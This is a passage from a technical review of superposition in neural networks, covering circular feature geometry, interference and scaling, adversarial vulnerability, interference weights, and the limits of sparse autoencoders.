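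The two theories also make slightly different assumptions. If similarity decays exponentially, the squared distance between nearby points is proportional to r rather than r², because the fastest waves separate even close neighbours. Removing those waves makes the curve smooth enough for the second theory. This may help explain why, in the text-embedding examples, Modell and colleagues had to project the embeddings onto a few principal components before distances matched a simple scale.

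### Circles that a task requires

A network can also learn a circle when its inputs have no circular correlations. The standard example is modular addition, where sums wrap around, so 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on this task computed the sums using sines and cosines of its inputs.

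As on the number circles in Llama, adding two numbers means adding their angles. Give each number a the angle θₐ = 360° × na/113, for some whole number n from 1 to 112. Subtracting 113 turns the angle through n full circles, so 120 and 7 land in the same place. The network can get the cosine of the combined angle from the coordinates of the inputs:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

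A similar formula gives the sine. The network can then score each possible answer c by cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. On a single circle, the next-best answer scores about 0.998, so combining circles with different values of n helps by widening the gap between the correct answer and the rest.

Prieto and colleagues trained a simpler network on addition modulo 113. It learned a vector of 100 numbers for each integer, joined the vectors for the two inputs, and passed them through three hidden layers. No pair of integers appeared more than once across the training and validation data, so no two integers were especially likely to occur together. The integer vectors still formed circles when projected onto the sine and cosine directions.

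Their second task used the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. The network received two cities and had to choose one of eight compass directions, such as north-west for Seattle relative to Denver. Subtracting the cities' coordinates is an easy way to answer. The researchers trained linear probes to read the coordinates of some cities from their vectors and tested the probes on other cities. The average R² was 0.98, and the held-out cities appeared in the right places on the map.

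Neither experiment has correlated inputs, but modular addition is the cleaner case. In a complete addition table, each integer occurs exactly once with every possible answer, so counting these pairs gives no information about the circle. In the city task, counting how often each city goes with each answer would already produce a rough map. For example, Miami is south of almost every other city on the list, so the answer is usually a southern direction when Miami comes first.

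### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Prieto and colleagues draw on these experiments to distinguish presence-coding features, which a linear classifier can detect, from value-coding features, which a linear readout recovers as numbers. Separate presence-coding features for January and February need no particular geometric relation to each other. On this account, they form a circle only if their correlations and a limit on the network's capacity push them into one.

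Plotting two value-coding features, such as latitude and longitude, against each other can produce a map or a circle because of the quantities they represent. The two directions can be perpendicular, so such a circle does not require superposition.

The researchers replaced parts of the learned vectors with their averages to test whether the networks relied on the value-coding directions. The table shows the accuracy on each task.

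| Part of the vectors left intact | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The middle row is the strongest evidence. The networks remained accurate with over 90% of the dimensions replaced, so a few value-coding directions contain most of what the tasks need. The small loss of accuracy may mean that the other directions contribute a little.

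In the last row, where the value-coding directions were removed, the average loss rose to 6.4 for cities and 11.7 for addition. Assigning every possible answer the same probability would give losses of 2.1 and 4.7. The networks therefore often assigned high probability to wrong answers, perhaps because the altered vectors were unlike any that occurred in training. Removing these directions breaks the computation, but the drop in accuracy does not reliably measure how much information they contain.

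We cannot determine from the definitions alone why a given circle exists, because the same circle can satisfy both. If the twelve months lie on a circle, a linear classifier can pick out each month, and a linear readout can give the cosine of its angle. The Wikipedia vectors of Karkada and colleagues illustrate the problem, since probes can decode years from them even though they were not trained to represent dates as numbers.

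Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the structure matches the correlations between feature activations. If it does, as for the months in their autoencoder, they attribute it to superposition. If the structure appears without such correlations, as in modular addition, they attribute it to value-coding features that the task requires.

### Geometry from individual links

Some geometry fits neither explanation. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise the links of a graph, a set of nodes joined in pairs. In their main graph, many separate paths of equal length led away from a central node. Given a node, the network had to name one of its neighbours.

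A network could memorise such links in two ways. In associative memory, the nodes' vectors are unrelated to each other, and a weight matrix stores which ones go together. In geometric memory, the vectors' inner products reflect how far apart the nodes are in the graph. Either method can give the right neighbours, but geometric memory also encodes relations between nodes that never appeared together in training.

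The networks learned a geometric arrangement in which the vector for a path's last node was closer to the vector for its first node than to those for the first nodes of other paths, even though several links separated the two ends. This happened in both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, including when the training data contained only individual links.

The arrangement was also useful for finding paths. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the links and on the first step towards the ends of 75% of the paths. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models could then predict the first step on the remaining paths, in some cases with 100% accuracy. A model with a geometric memory can choose the first node whose vector is closest to that of the end, whereas one with an associative memory would have to follow the path back one link at a time.

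Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue against three obvious explanations:

- **The task requires it.** The geometry also formed when the networks only had to name neighbours, which does not require any knowledge of whole paths.
- **There is no room for a lookup table.** On small graphs, the same architectures could memorise the links associatively when the researchers froze the node vectors. The geometry also formed in wide networks without weight decay or dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.
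- **A lookup table is harder to learn.** On one small graph, associative memory formed in two training steps, while geometric memory took about 100.

They trace the geometry to a bias towards the leading eigenvectors of the graph. In a simpler two-layer model, this bias arises during training without any of these pressures, but they leave the full explanation for transformers open.

A calendar example, which is not from the paper, shows how circles can arise. Suppose a network memorises only which months are next to each other. The table of links has a 1 for each pair of neighbouring months and a 0 everywhere else, so it is circulant and its eigenvectors are waves around the year. A wave with n cycles has the eigenvalue 2 cos(30° × n), which is 1.73 for n = 1 and 1 for n = 2. Apart from the constant wave, the two one-cycle waves have the largest positive eigenvalue, and together they place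 the months on a circle. A network that favours these eigenvectors would place January opposite July, although no training example mentions both.

These results weaken the proposed test, because a shape can appear without direct co-activation and without a task that needs it. They also show that meaningful geometry can arise without small weights or a narrow layer. They do not refute Prieto and colleagues' explanation for their autoencoder, since reproducing an input and predicting a neighbour are different objectives.

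### Which account fits the months?

For any particular circle, we can first try to predict it from pairwise counts, before looking at the weights. If the circle comes from text statistics, the counts should predict the order of the points and the relative sizes of the waves. If co-occurrence also fades smoothly with distance, the slowest wave should be the largest. The task can favour different waves. For addition modulo 113, a wave that goes round n times between 0 and 112 works equally well for every n from 1 to 112, so the task gives no reason for 41 and 42 to be next to each other. If the largest wave went round many times, smoothly fading co-occurrence would be a poor explanation.

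A mismatch with the counts would not show that the task is responsible, because the way a model processes its input can also create waves. One of Llama's number circles has a period of 10, which would help with decimal addition. But Gemma has similar activations for years with the same last digit, which shows that a period of 10 can also arise when a model processes numbers digit by digit.

Changing the training data would be a stronger test. Researchers would have to scramble the seasonal pattern across the whole vocabulary while keeping the questions that require calendar arithmetic. Erasing only the co-occurrences of month names would not be enough, since other seasonal words can restore the circle. If the circle survived, the task would be sufficient to produce it. Researchers could also remove the calendar questions and keep the seasonal text. Word2vec comes close to this second experiment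 because it learns only from nearby words, and it still produces a circle of months.

Text statistics are therefore sufficient to produce a circle of months, and they are the simpler explanation for the circle in GPT-2, which cannot do calendar arithmetic. Interventions on Llama and Mistral suggest that those models do use their circles. Text statistics could have produced the circles in those models too, and later layers could then have learned to use them during training.

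The task might also change a circle that the text first produced. Researchers could test this by saving copies of a model throughout its training and measuring the circle and the model's accuracy on calendar questions in each copy. If the circle reached the shape predicted by the counts before accuracy improved, and then stayed the same, the task would explain little of its shape. If the circle became more regular as accuracy rose, or if the relative sizes of its waves moved away from the prediction, the task would probably have contributed.

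Representing the season as a value can help a language model predict the next word, even without calendar questions. A passage about skiing makes "December" more likely than "August", so an estimate of the time of year is useful before any month appears. Text statistics and the task are harder to separate here than in modular addition, because the model's task is to predict text. Researchers could test for such an estimate using passages that imply a season without naming a month or using any strongly seasonal word. If a readout fitted to month names also recovered the season from those passages, the circle would encode a value the model had inferred, as well as which month names were present.

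## What harm does interference do in trained networks?

As language models get larger, their loss, or error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that interference causes part of this loss, and that wider models do better because their features overlap less. If so, interference raises every language model's loss on ordinary text.

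### Loss and the width of a model

The argument starts from the minimum total of squared overlaps, which is d(d − m)/m for d directions of length 1. Dividing by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs gives an average squared overlap of at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

which is close to 1/m when d is much larger than m. The squared error from a false reading is proportional to the squared overlap that causes it. A network that stores all its features and spreads them out evenly should therefore have a loss proportional to 1/m, and doubling its width should halve the loss.

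Liu and colleagues tested this in the tied ReLU autoencoder, with up to 10,240 independent features, some more common than others, and widths m from 8 to 1,024. They kept the data the same and used weight decay to vary the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored roughly the m most common features, and the directions for the other features shrank to almost nothing. When they reversed the penalty so that it pulled every direction towards a length of 1, the network stored all the features, with some overlap between their directions.

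In the first case, nearly all the loss came from features that the network had left out, so the effect of width depended on how common those features were. In the second, the loss was close to proportional to 1/m for three different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. It fell faster than 1/m when a few features were far more common than the rest. The networks with more superposition also had a lower loss at the same width. Interference does harm compared with having more dimensions, but in these experiments it did less harm than leaving features out.

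For real models, Liu and colleagues took four families of open language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, whose direction is the vector that the model uses to score that token. The average squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses on four text datasets with the formula

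L = C/mᵃ + L₀

Here L₀ represents the uncertainty about the next word that remains however wide the model is, and it is a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The best-fitting value of a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts the first term by about 47%. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

These numbers agree with the theory but don't establish it. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared cosine of 1/m, so the overlaps would look much the same if training had not arranged the tokens. The exponent is more informative, but wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss must depend on how well those layers process the text, and suggest that this part falls at a similar rate because designers keep width and depth roughly in balance. If so, an exponent near 1 isn't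 enough to determine how much of the loss comes from overlap. They also mention an earlier theory in which the loss falls as 1/m because wider networks average out noise across parameters that do the same job, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

They also did not change the amount of superposition in a language model, although they had done so in the autoencoder. A more direct test would be to train several models with the same width, depth and data but different amounts of overlap between the token vectors.

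The autoencoder's features were independent, so all of its interference came from unrelated features and none of it could help. In the language models, interference comes from both related and unrelated tokens. Liu and colleagues note that "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", which draws their vectors together. The average squared overlap includes both this closeness and accidental overlap between unrelated tokens, but only the accidental overlap should shrink as models get wider.

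The distinction also matters for their suggestion that developers encourage superposition, for instance by avoiding weight decay. When features were independent, weight decay reduced superposition by removing the rarer ones. In Prieto and colleagues' analysis of correlated features, weight decay encourages the features to share a direction, so avoiding it could also remove some of the helpful overlap.

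### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, though a person would still classify it correctly. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could be one cause, because small changes to many features can together distort the value read for another feature.

A short calculation shows how. Suppose that all feature directions have length 1, and ignore the bias and the ReLU. If the feature values change by small amounts whose squares add up to ε², the reading of feature i can change by at most

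ε √(Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²) = ε / √Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is the feature's dimensionality. The reading of a feature with a dimension to itself can shift by at most ε, and only if the feature itself has changed. In the pentagon, where Dᵢ is 2/5, the limit is about 1.6ε. If Dᵢ is 1/20, the limit is about 4.5ε, and nearly all of the shift comes from other features. On ordinary inputs such contributions partly cancel, but an adversarial change makes them all push in the same direction. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

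Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. They trained 30 autoencoders with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each on data with a different sparsity. Networks trained on sparser features had more superposition and were more vulnerable, apart from a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Sparsity also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make the networks look more robust.

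They then trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. But they were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

The evidence from a real network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to withstand adversarial changes of different sizes. The true features of such a network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in for superposition. With the same number of active dictionary features, the error was lower for the more robust versions. They could not think of an explanation other than reduced superposition, but robust training might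 also leave the activations with fewer important directions of variation, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped less.

Adversarial images also activated more dictionary features than ordinary ones. In the last group of layers, the stronger of two attacks raised the average from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that attacks exploit many interfering features at once, but the dictionary may also represent adversarial images less efficiently because it was trained on ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether it causes vulnerability there.

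### Which changes succeed?

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that which small changes will fool a network depends on which directions overlap, not on the amount of superposition. All four researchers also worked on the case for helpful interference.

In their toy task, each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The network had fewer dimensions than classes. Because this rule is exact, the researchers could tell whether a small change to the input had altered the correct answer or only made the network answer incorrectly. They predicted the most effective change from the class directions. The successful changes found by a standard search were close to this prediction, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97.

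With as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack fell as more classes shared the same space. In two dimensions, it dropped from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. In five dimensions, it dropped from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with twenty.

Correlations in the training data made the weaknesses more predictable. When the evidence for different classes was independent, only 5% of the changes that fooled one network also fooled another trained from a different random start. In a second version, the classes lay on a circle and neighbouring ones tended to have evidence together. All the networks then learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of the changes that fooled one also fooled another.

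In a third version, the classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together, and the two directions in each pair became perpendicular. This looks like the reverse of Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoder, in which words that often occur together have similar directions. The tasks probably explain the difference. The autoencoder has to reconstruct both words, so each can serve as evidence for the other. The classifier has to identify which of two classes has more evidence, and overlap makes that comparison harder. Whether overlap between correlated features helps therefore depends on the task, as well as on how often the features occur together.

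Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture like that of language models. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores, which forced the class directions to overlap. One successful attack made a network mistake a truck for a car, and also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They compared side effects like these with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

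| Width of the layer | Average size of cosine between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects well in narrow layers, but they seem to have little to do with whether an attack succeeds. The average overlap fell by a factor of five from the narrowest layer to the widest, while accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. The attacks worked so often at every width that a modest benefit from lower overlap might be hard to see, so weaker attacks would be a better test. Overlap in earlier layers could also matter, since widening the last layer doesn't remove it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only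 that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The toy task supports this claim much better than the image classifiers do.

Weight decay had a similar effect to a narrow layer. As the researchers increased it from 0.1 to 2.0 in a network without the narrow layer, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

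In the image classifiers, both related and unrelated classes overlapped. Similar classes, such as cat and dog, had similar directions, and the overall pattern changed little between training runs. Each image has only one label, so classes occurring together cannot explain this similarity. Stevinson and colleagues think the arrangement reflects which classes the network tends to confuse. When they started from a network that was pretrained on millions of other images and made almost no mistakes, the classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied between runs.

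### Overlaps that recur across models

*Signal in the Noise* (2025), a study of language models, describes cases where the same unrelated features overlap in separately trained models. This should not happen if overlap were only a by-product of limited space. The paper selects pairs of features that interfere strongly although their meanings differ, and that have close counterparts in another model. It argues that this interference transfers between models and predicts how interventions affect the models.

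To check whether the pairs were unrelated, the researchers sampled 3,800 of them. They matched each one with a pair whose meanings were equally similar but which interfered much less, then asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, which pair's members were more closely related. They take the results as evidence that the strongly interfering pairs are unrelated, although language models detected hidden associations in some of them.

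Features with different meanings can still occur together, as those for the Golden Gate Bridge and the 1906 earthquake might, so a side effect between two such features may not be purely harmful, even if they have no obvious connection. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, separately trained networks agreed closely only when the data were strongly correlated, so recurring overlaps may have a common cause in the training text. Counting how often the two features in each pair are active on the same token would help show whether they are unrelated in the sense that matters for helpful interference.

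### Connections without a purpose

Interference also makes networks harder to understand. Researchers who have identified a network's features would like to work out from its weights how each feature affects those in later layers. In the simplest case, the strength of the connection between two features is the inner product of the direction that writes the first and the direction that reads the second. Because these directions share a limited space, most pairs of features have some connection, whether or not it is useful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls the useless connections interference weights.

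The Gram matrix of the tied autoencoder shows a simple example of interference. An ideal network would connect each feature only to its own output. The pentagon has these five connections but also twenty others, ten with a strength of 0.31 and ten with a strength of −0.81.

When Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starts, the useful weights were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights had similar strengths, so ignoring the weak ones would not have separated the two kinds. The researchers describe all these results as very preliminary.

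Another experiment used two sets of 100 features in which features from different sets never occurred together. Connections between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were large and negative. Such connections should do little harm on the training data, because the ReLU removes negative interference. They could still mislead someone trying to work out the network's computation from its weights.

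In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

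The researchers measured how much each connection changes the model's output probabilities and, for a sample of connections, whether removing the connection raises or lowers the loss. A connection's strength was a poor guide to either. For example, the connection from "IN" to "utions" changes the output about a thousand times less than the most influential connections from "IN", because other contributions keep the score of "utions" low. Across the model, the connections with the most effect on the output were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3.

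Individual interference weights therefore seem to do little damage to this model's predictions. Some might have shrunk with more training, since the loss was still falling when training stopped. Interference weights do more damage to interpretation. Written out in full, the model has about 331 million connections, over a hundred times its number of parameters. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average, so tens of millions would remain to interpret even if researchers could remove every interference weight.

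Some of these connections clearly join unrelated things. For example, a feature for the ends of French words connects strongly to tokens in Arabic script. The case of "utions" is less clear, because its direction may be close to those of other word endings that do follow "IN". If so, the error is a side effect of overlap between related tokens. Comparing the tokens' directions could test this.

### When a familiar context misleads

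Overlap between related features is risky because it helps only when the features follow their usual pattern. Suppose feature 1 in the earlier circle of twelve is 0, but the other eleven have the values they normally have when it is 1. The network's reading for feature 1 is still 0.83, because the other features supply 5/6 of it. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress such false positives, but the network may then miss a feature that appears without its usual context, as it does with "Beatles".

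The errors can be large if the correlations between features change across the data. In the earlier two-feature example, when 80% of the inputs with one feature also contained the other, pointing the features in the same direction gave an eighth of the error that pointing them in opposite directions did. If a network learns the same-direction arrangement and the features then become independent, its error is more than nine times what opposite directions would have given.

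The noisy version of the circle shows the same effect. If the features keep their means and variances but become uncorrelated, the total error rises from 1.0 to 6.0. Each feature's recovery score falls from about 0.86 to ‖wᵢ‖², or about 0.17, because only its own signal still carries information about it.

Prieto and colleagues measured part of this problem by testing a few words on their own, but a passage with no other words is an extreme case. Adversarial examples are another, because they can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data.

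Stevinson and colleagues also tested their image classifiers on images with blur, noise and simulated weather. At every width of the narrow layer, the classifiers kept 85% to 87% of their accuracy on ordinary images, so greater overlap between classes did not make these changes more damaging. However, these tests did not deliberately change which features occur together, and neither group trained a network on one set of correlations and tested it on another.

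The word autoencoder would suit such an experiment. Researchers could insert "Beatles" into passages about gardening and delete it from passages about the band, then count how often the network misses the word or reports it wrongly. They could repeat this for thousands of words at several network widths. If overlap causes the errors, they should become rarer as the network widens and the directions of related words become perpendicular. Researchers would also need to test untied autoencoders, which could make similar errors because they can rely on context without any overlap.

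## Can sparse autoencoders recover features whose overlap carries meaning?

Much of the evidence about how language models arrange their features comes from dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions, but the objective doesn't require the angles between those directions to match the angles between the model's own features. When features are correlated, an autoencoder can often lower its loss by learning the wrong angles, and correlated features are the ones whose overlap might help the model.

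### Merging features that occur together

Each entry in a dictionary is a learned direction with a coefficient that measures how active it is. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when a dictionary has fewer entries than there are features. In one experiment, the activations contained two features with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, and the dictionary had a single entry. Feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs. Feature 2 was present on a fifth of those inputs and on no others.

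Ideally, the entry would learn w₁ and ignore feature 2. But when feature 1 is present, the average activation is w₁ + 0.2w₂, and using this mixture instead of w₁ lowers the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.04. The trained entry did mix the two, with about a quarter as much w₂ as w₁. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent it, because feature 2 never appears without feature 1, so the mixture does not make the entry active more often.

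They also tried three other relationships between the features:

- **Independent:** the entry learned w₁ correctly.
- **Positively correlated:** the entry mixed in some of w₂ when the sparsity penalty was weak, but not when it was strong.
- **Negatively correlated:** the entry mixed in a negative amount of w₂, whatever the penalty.

With two entries, the dictionary learned the right directions for both kinds of correlated features.

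Hedging closely resembles the mechanism Prieto and colleagues describe. Their autoencoder gives correlated features overlapping directions because it has too few dimensions, while a narrow dictionary mixes them because it has too few entries. In both cases, the presence of one feature is evidence about another. The directions a narrow dictionary learns for related features could therefore overlap even if the model stores those features along perpendicular directions.

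For example, suppose two entries track perpendicular features, and each also mixes in 0.3 of the same third feature, which has no entry of its own. Their cosine is then 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08. Nearest neighbours among thousands of random directions can have a cosine at least that high. If the two entries share ten such features, their cosine rises to 0.47. Entries about the same topic might well share that many.

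To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary, added 64 entries, and trained it further alongside a copy without the additions. If the old entries had mixed in features that the new ones now tracked, the old entries' directions should shift along the new ones. They shifted more along the new directions than along random ones at every width from 128 to 65,536 entries, and much more at widths of 4,096 and below. In a case study, the researchers added a single entry, which learned to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old entry that lost the largest component along the new entry's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link a page to its stylesheets.

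Hedging may not explain all of the shift, since a new entry could also cover part of a curve and displace the neighbouring entries. But Li and colleagues used a dictionary for the same layer of this model, with a width in this range, so some of the overlap they found could come from hedging.

### When a specific entry replaces a general one

Making the dictionary wider reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which a specific entry activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Chanin and colleagues give the example of an entry for US cities that stays inactive for New York and Detroit, which have their own entries.

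The sparsity penalty causes this, just as it can favour separate entries for "bird" and "fish" over a shared one for "animal". Suppose w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular directions, where w₁ stands for "US city" and w₂ for whatever distinguishes Detroit. If the Detroit entry learns (w₁ + w₂)/√2, it can rebuild the activation alone, and the general entry can switch off.

Absorption can reverse the evidence a dictionary gives about whether features that occur together overlap more. In the model, the two features are perpendicular, and the general one is always present when the specific one is. Their dictionary entries, however, have a cosine of 0.71 and are never active together.

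The earlier *A is for Absorption* (2024) searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, for entries that track a token's first letter. Many entries seemed to do so, but they varied widely in how many tokens they missed or wrongly included, and no dictionary identified first letters as well as a linear probe. In a case study, the first-letter entry failed to activate, while another entry carried the first-letter information that affected the model's output. Changing the dictionary's settings reduced the problem but did not remove it.

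The penalty can also favour entries for combinations, such as "red triangle" in addition to "red" and "triangle". In the earlier example, two features each appear on 5% of inputs, and 80% of the inputs that contain one also contain the other. If their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a dictionary with an entry for each has coefficients that sum to 0.10 on average. Adding an entry for the combination lowers this to about 0.077. The new entry overlaps with both of the others, so the dictionary contains overlap that the two features don't have.

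*Tree SAE* (2026) describes a dictionary design that learns hierarchies. It tests for such combinations by averaging the cosine similarity between each entry and the entry most similar to it, and treats a high average as a sign that several entries represent the same information. But if the model's features overlap, a dictionary that recovered them perfectly would also have a high average, so the measure cannot distinguish a fault in the dictionary from real structure in the model.

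### Cutting a curve into pieces

The sparsity penalty also makes dictionaries spread many directions around a circle. Suppose the points lie at distance 1 from the centre and coefficients cannot be negative. Three directions 120° apart can reconstruct every point exactly, but a point midway between two of them needs a coefficient of 1 on each, for a total of 2. With twelve directions 30° apart, the total never exceeds 1.04, and neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.87.

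These twelve directions could look much the same whether the model has a separate presence-coding feature for each month or two value-coding features for the cosine and sine of the time of year, so the dictionary alone is poor evidence for either account.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capture from tiling. In capture, a small fixed group of entries, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, can rebuild every point on the shape. In tiling, each entry covers part of the shape. Tiling can take the form of shattering, where different parts of the shape use almost entirely different entries, or dilution, where the sets of active entries overlap a lot from one part to the next but no small group accounts for the whole shape.

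They first tested this on 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, placed at random in 128 dimensions. Each input was the sum of points from a few of the shapes. The dictionary captured the shapes best when it could use about four entries per input. When it could use fewer, unrelated shapes shared entries, and when it could use more, many redundant entries were active for each point.

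They then trained five kinds of dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, rebuilding a shape took far more entries than the shape had dimensions, which fits dilution. Some entries for calendar years tracked the last digit, activating every ten years, and others tracked the decade. Different entries responded to different days of the week. The information about each shape was still present, but it was spread across several entries.

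To recover a shape, researchers then have to work out which entries belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of doing this, using three entries each for days, colours and temperature. The cosines between directions did not separate the three groups, but Engels and colleagues did find circles by clustering with cosines. Three entries spread evenly around a circle have cosines of −0.5 with each other, so using only three entries per group may have made the task harder.

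Two measures of which entries are active together worked better. One was how often one entry is active when another is. The other was an Ising model, a method from physics that treats each entry as on or off. It estimates how strongly each pair attracts (tends to be active together) or repels (tends not to be), after accounting for how often each entry is active and for indirect links through other entries. The entries attract each other in a captured shape, repel each other in a shattered one, and do some of each in a diluted one.

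The Ising model recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias in a dictionary for Llama, along with a previously unknown group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But it cannot fully distinguish entries that describe one shape from entries for concepts that often appear in the same text. For example, entries for the Golden Gate Bridge and the 1906 earthquake could attract each other even if they are separate features. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping entries after training as a workaround.

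### Each design assumes a geometry

The choice of dictionary also affects which shapes researchers can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the rule for deciding which entries are active amounts to an assumption about how concepts are arranged. They compared three common designs:

| Design | How it chooses active entries | Arrangement it suits |
|---|---|---|
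| ReLU | Each entry has its own threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | As above, but coefficients jump up from zero at the threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | The k largest coefficients stay and the rest become zero | Concepts differ in angle and need the same number of entries |

They tested the first assumption with clusters of points in a plane. The ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries had entries that identified an outlying cluster perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1. For a cluster nearer the centre, which no straight line could separate from the others, their F1 scores stayed below about 0.5.

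In tests on five clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs adjusted the number of active entries to each cluster.

A calculation that is not from the paper shows how such assumptions could affect a circle of months. Suppose a ReLU entry for December is active when the inner product with its direction exceeds 0.97. At distance 1 from the centre, the entry is active over an arc of about 30°, which contains only December. But Engels and colleagues found that the distance from the centre varies with how strongly the feature is active. At distance 2, the same entry is active up to about 61° on either side, from October to February. A TopK dictionary that picks the nearest direction chooses the same entry at both distances, so the two dictionaries could differ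 in which months appear to occur together.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which an entry is active when its learned point is close to the activation compared with the other entries' points. SpaDE had entries with an F1 score of 1 for both clusters in the plane. It also had the most specific entries for parts of speech in a small language model and for image classes in a vision model.

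However, they studied only concepts that exclude each other, and they treated entries that were active for several concepts as poorly specialised, though such entries might be correct for correlated features. The results show that an autoencoder's design matters, but they don't show that SpaDE would recover the overlap between words like "December" and "Christmas".

### High scores from nearly random directions

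Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well it rebuilds activations, how easily people or language models can describe its entries, and how well editing those entries changes the model's output. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores on these measures show that a dictionary has found the right directions.

The first experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 independent features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four dictionary designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but one of the other designs, BatchTopK, which chooses the largest coefficients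 across a batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. So the activations contained enough information to find the directions, but a dictionary could explain most of the variance without finding them.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers compared fully trained dictionaries with restricted ones. In one restricted version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In another, the directions never changed. In a third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, and training could change only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2b, with about 160 active entries per token.

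| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single entry at detecting a concept | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starts | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

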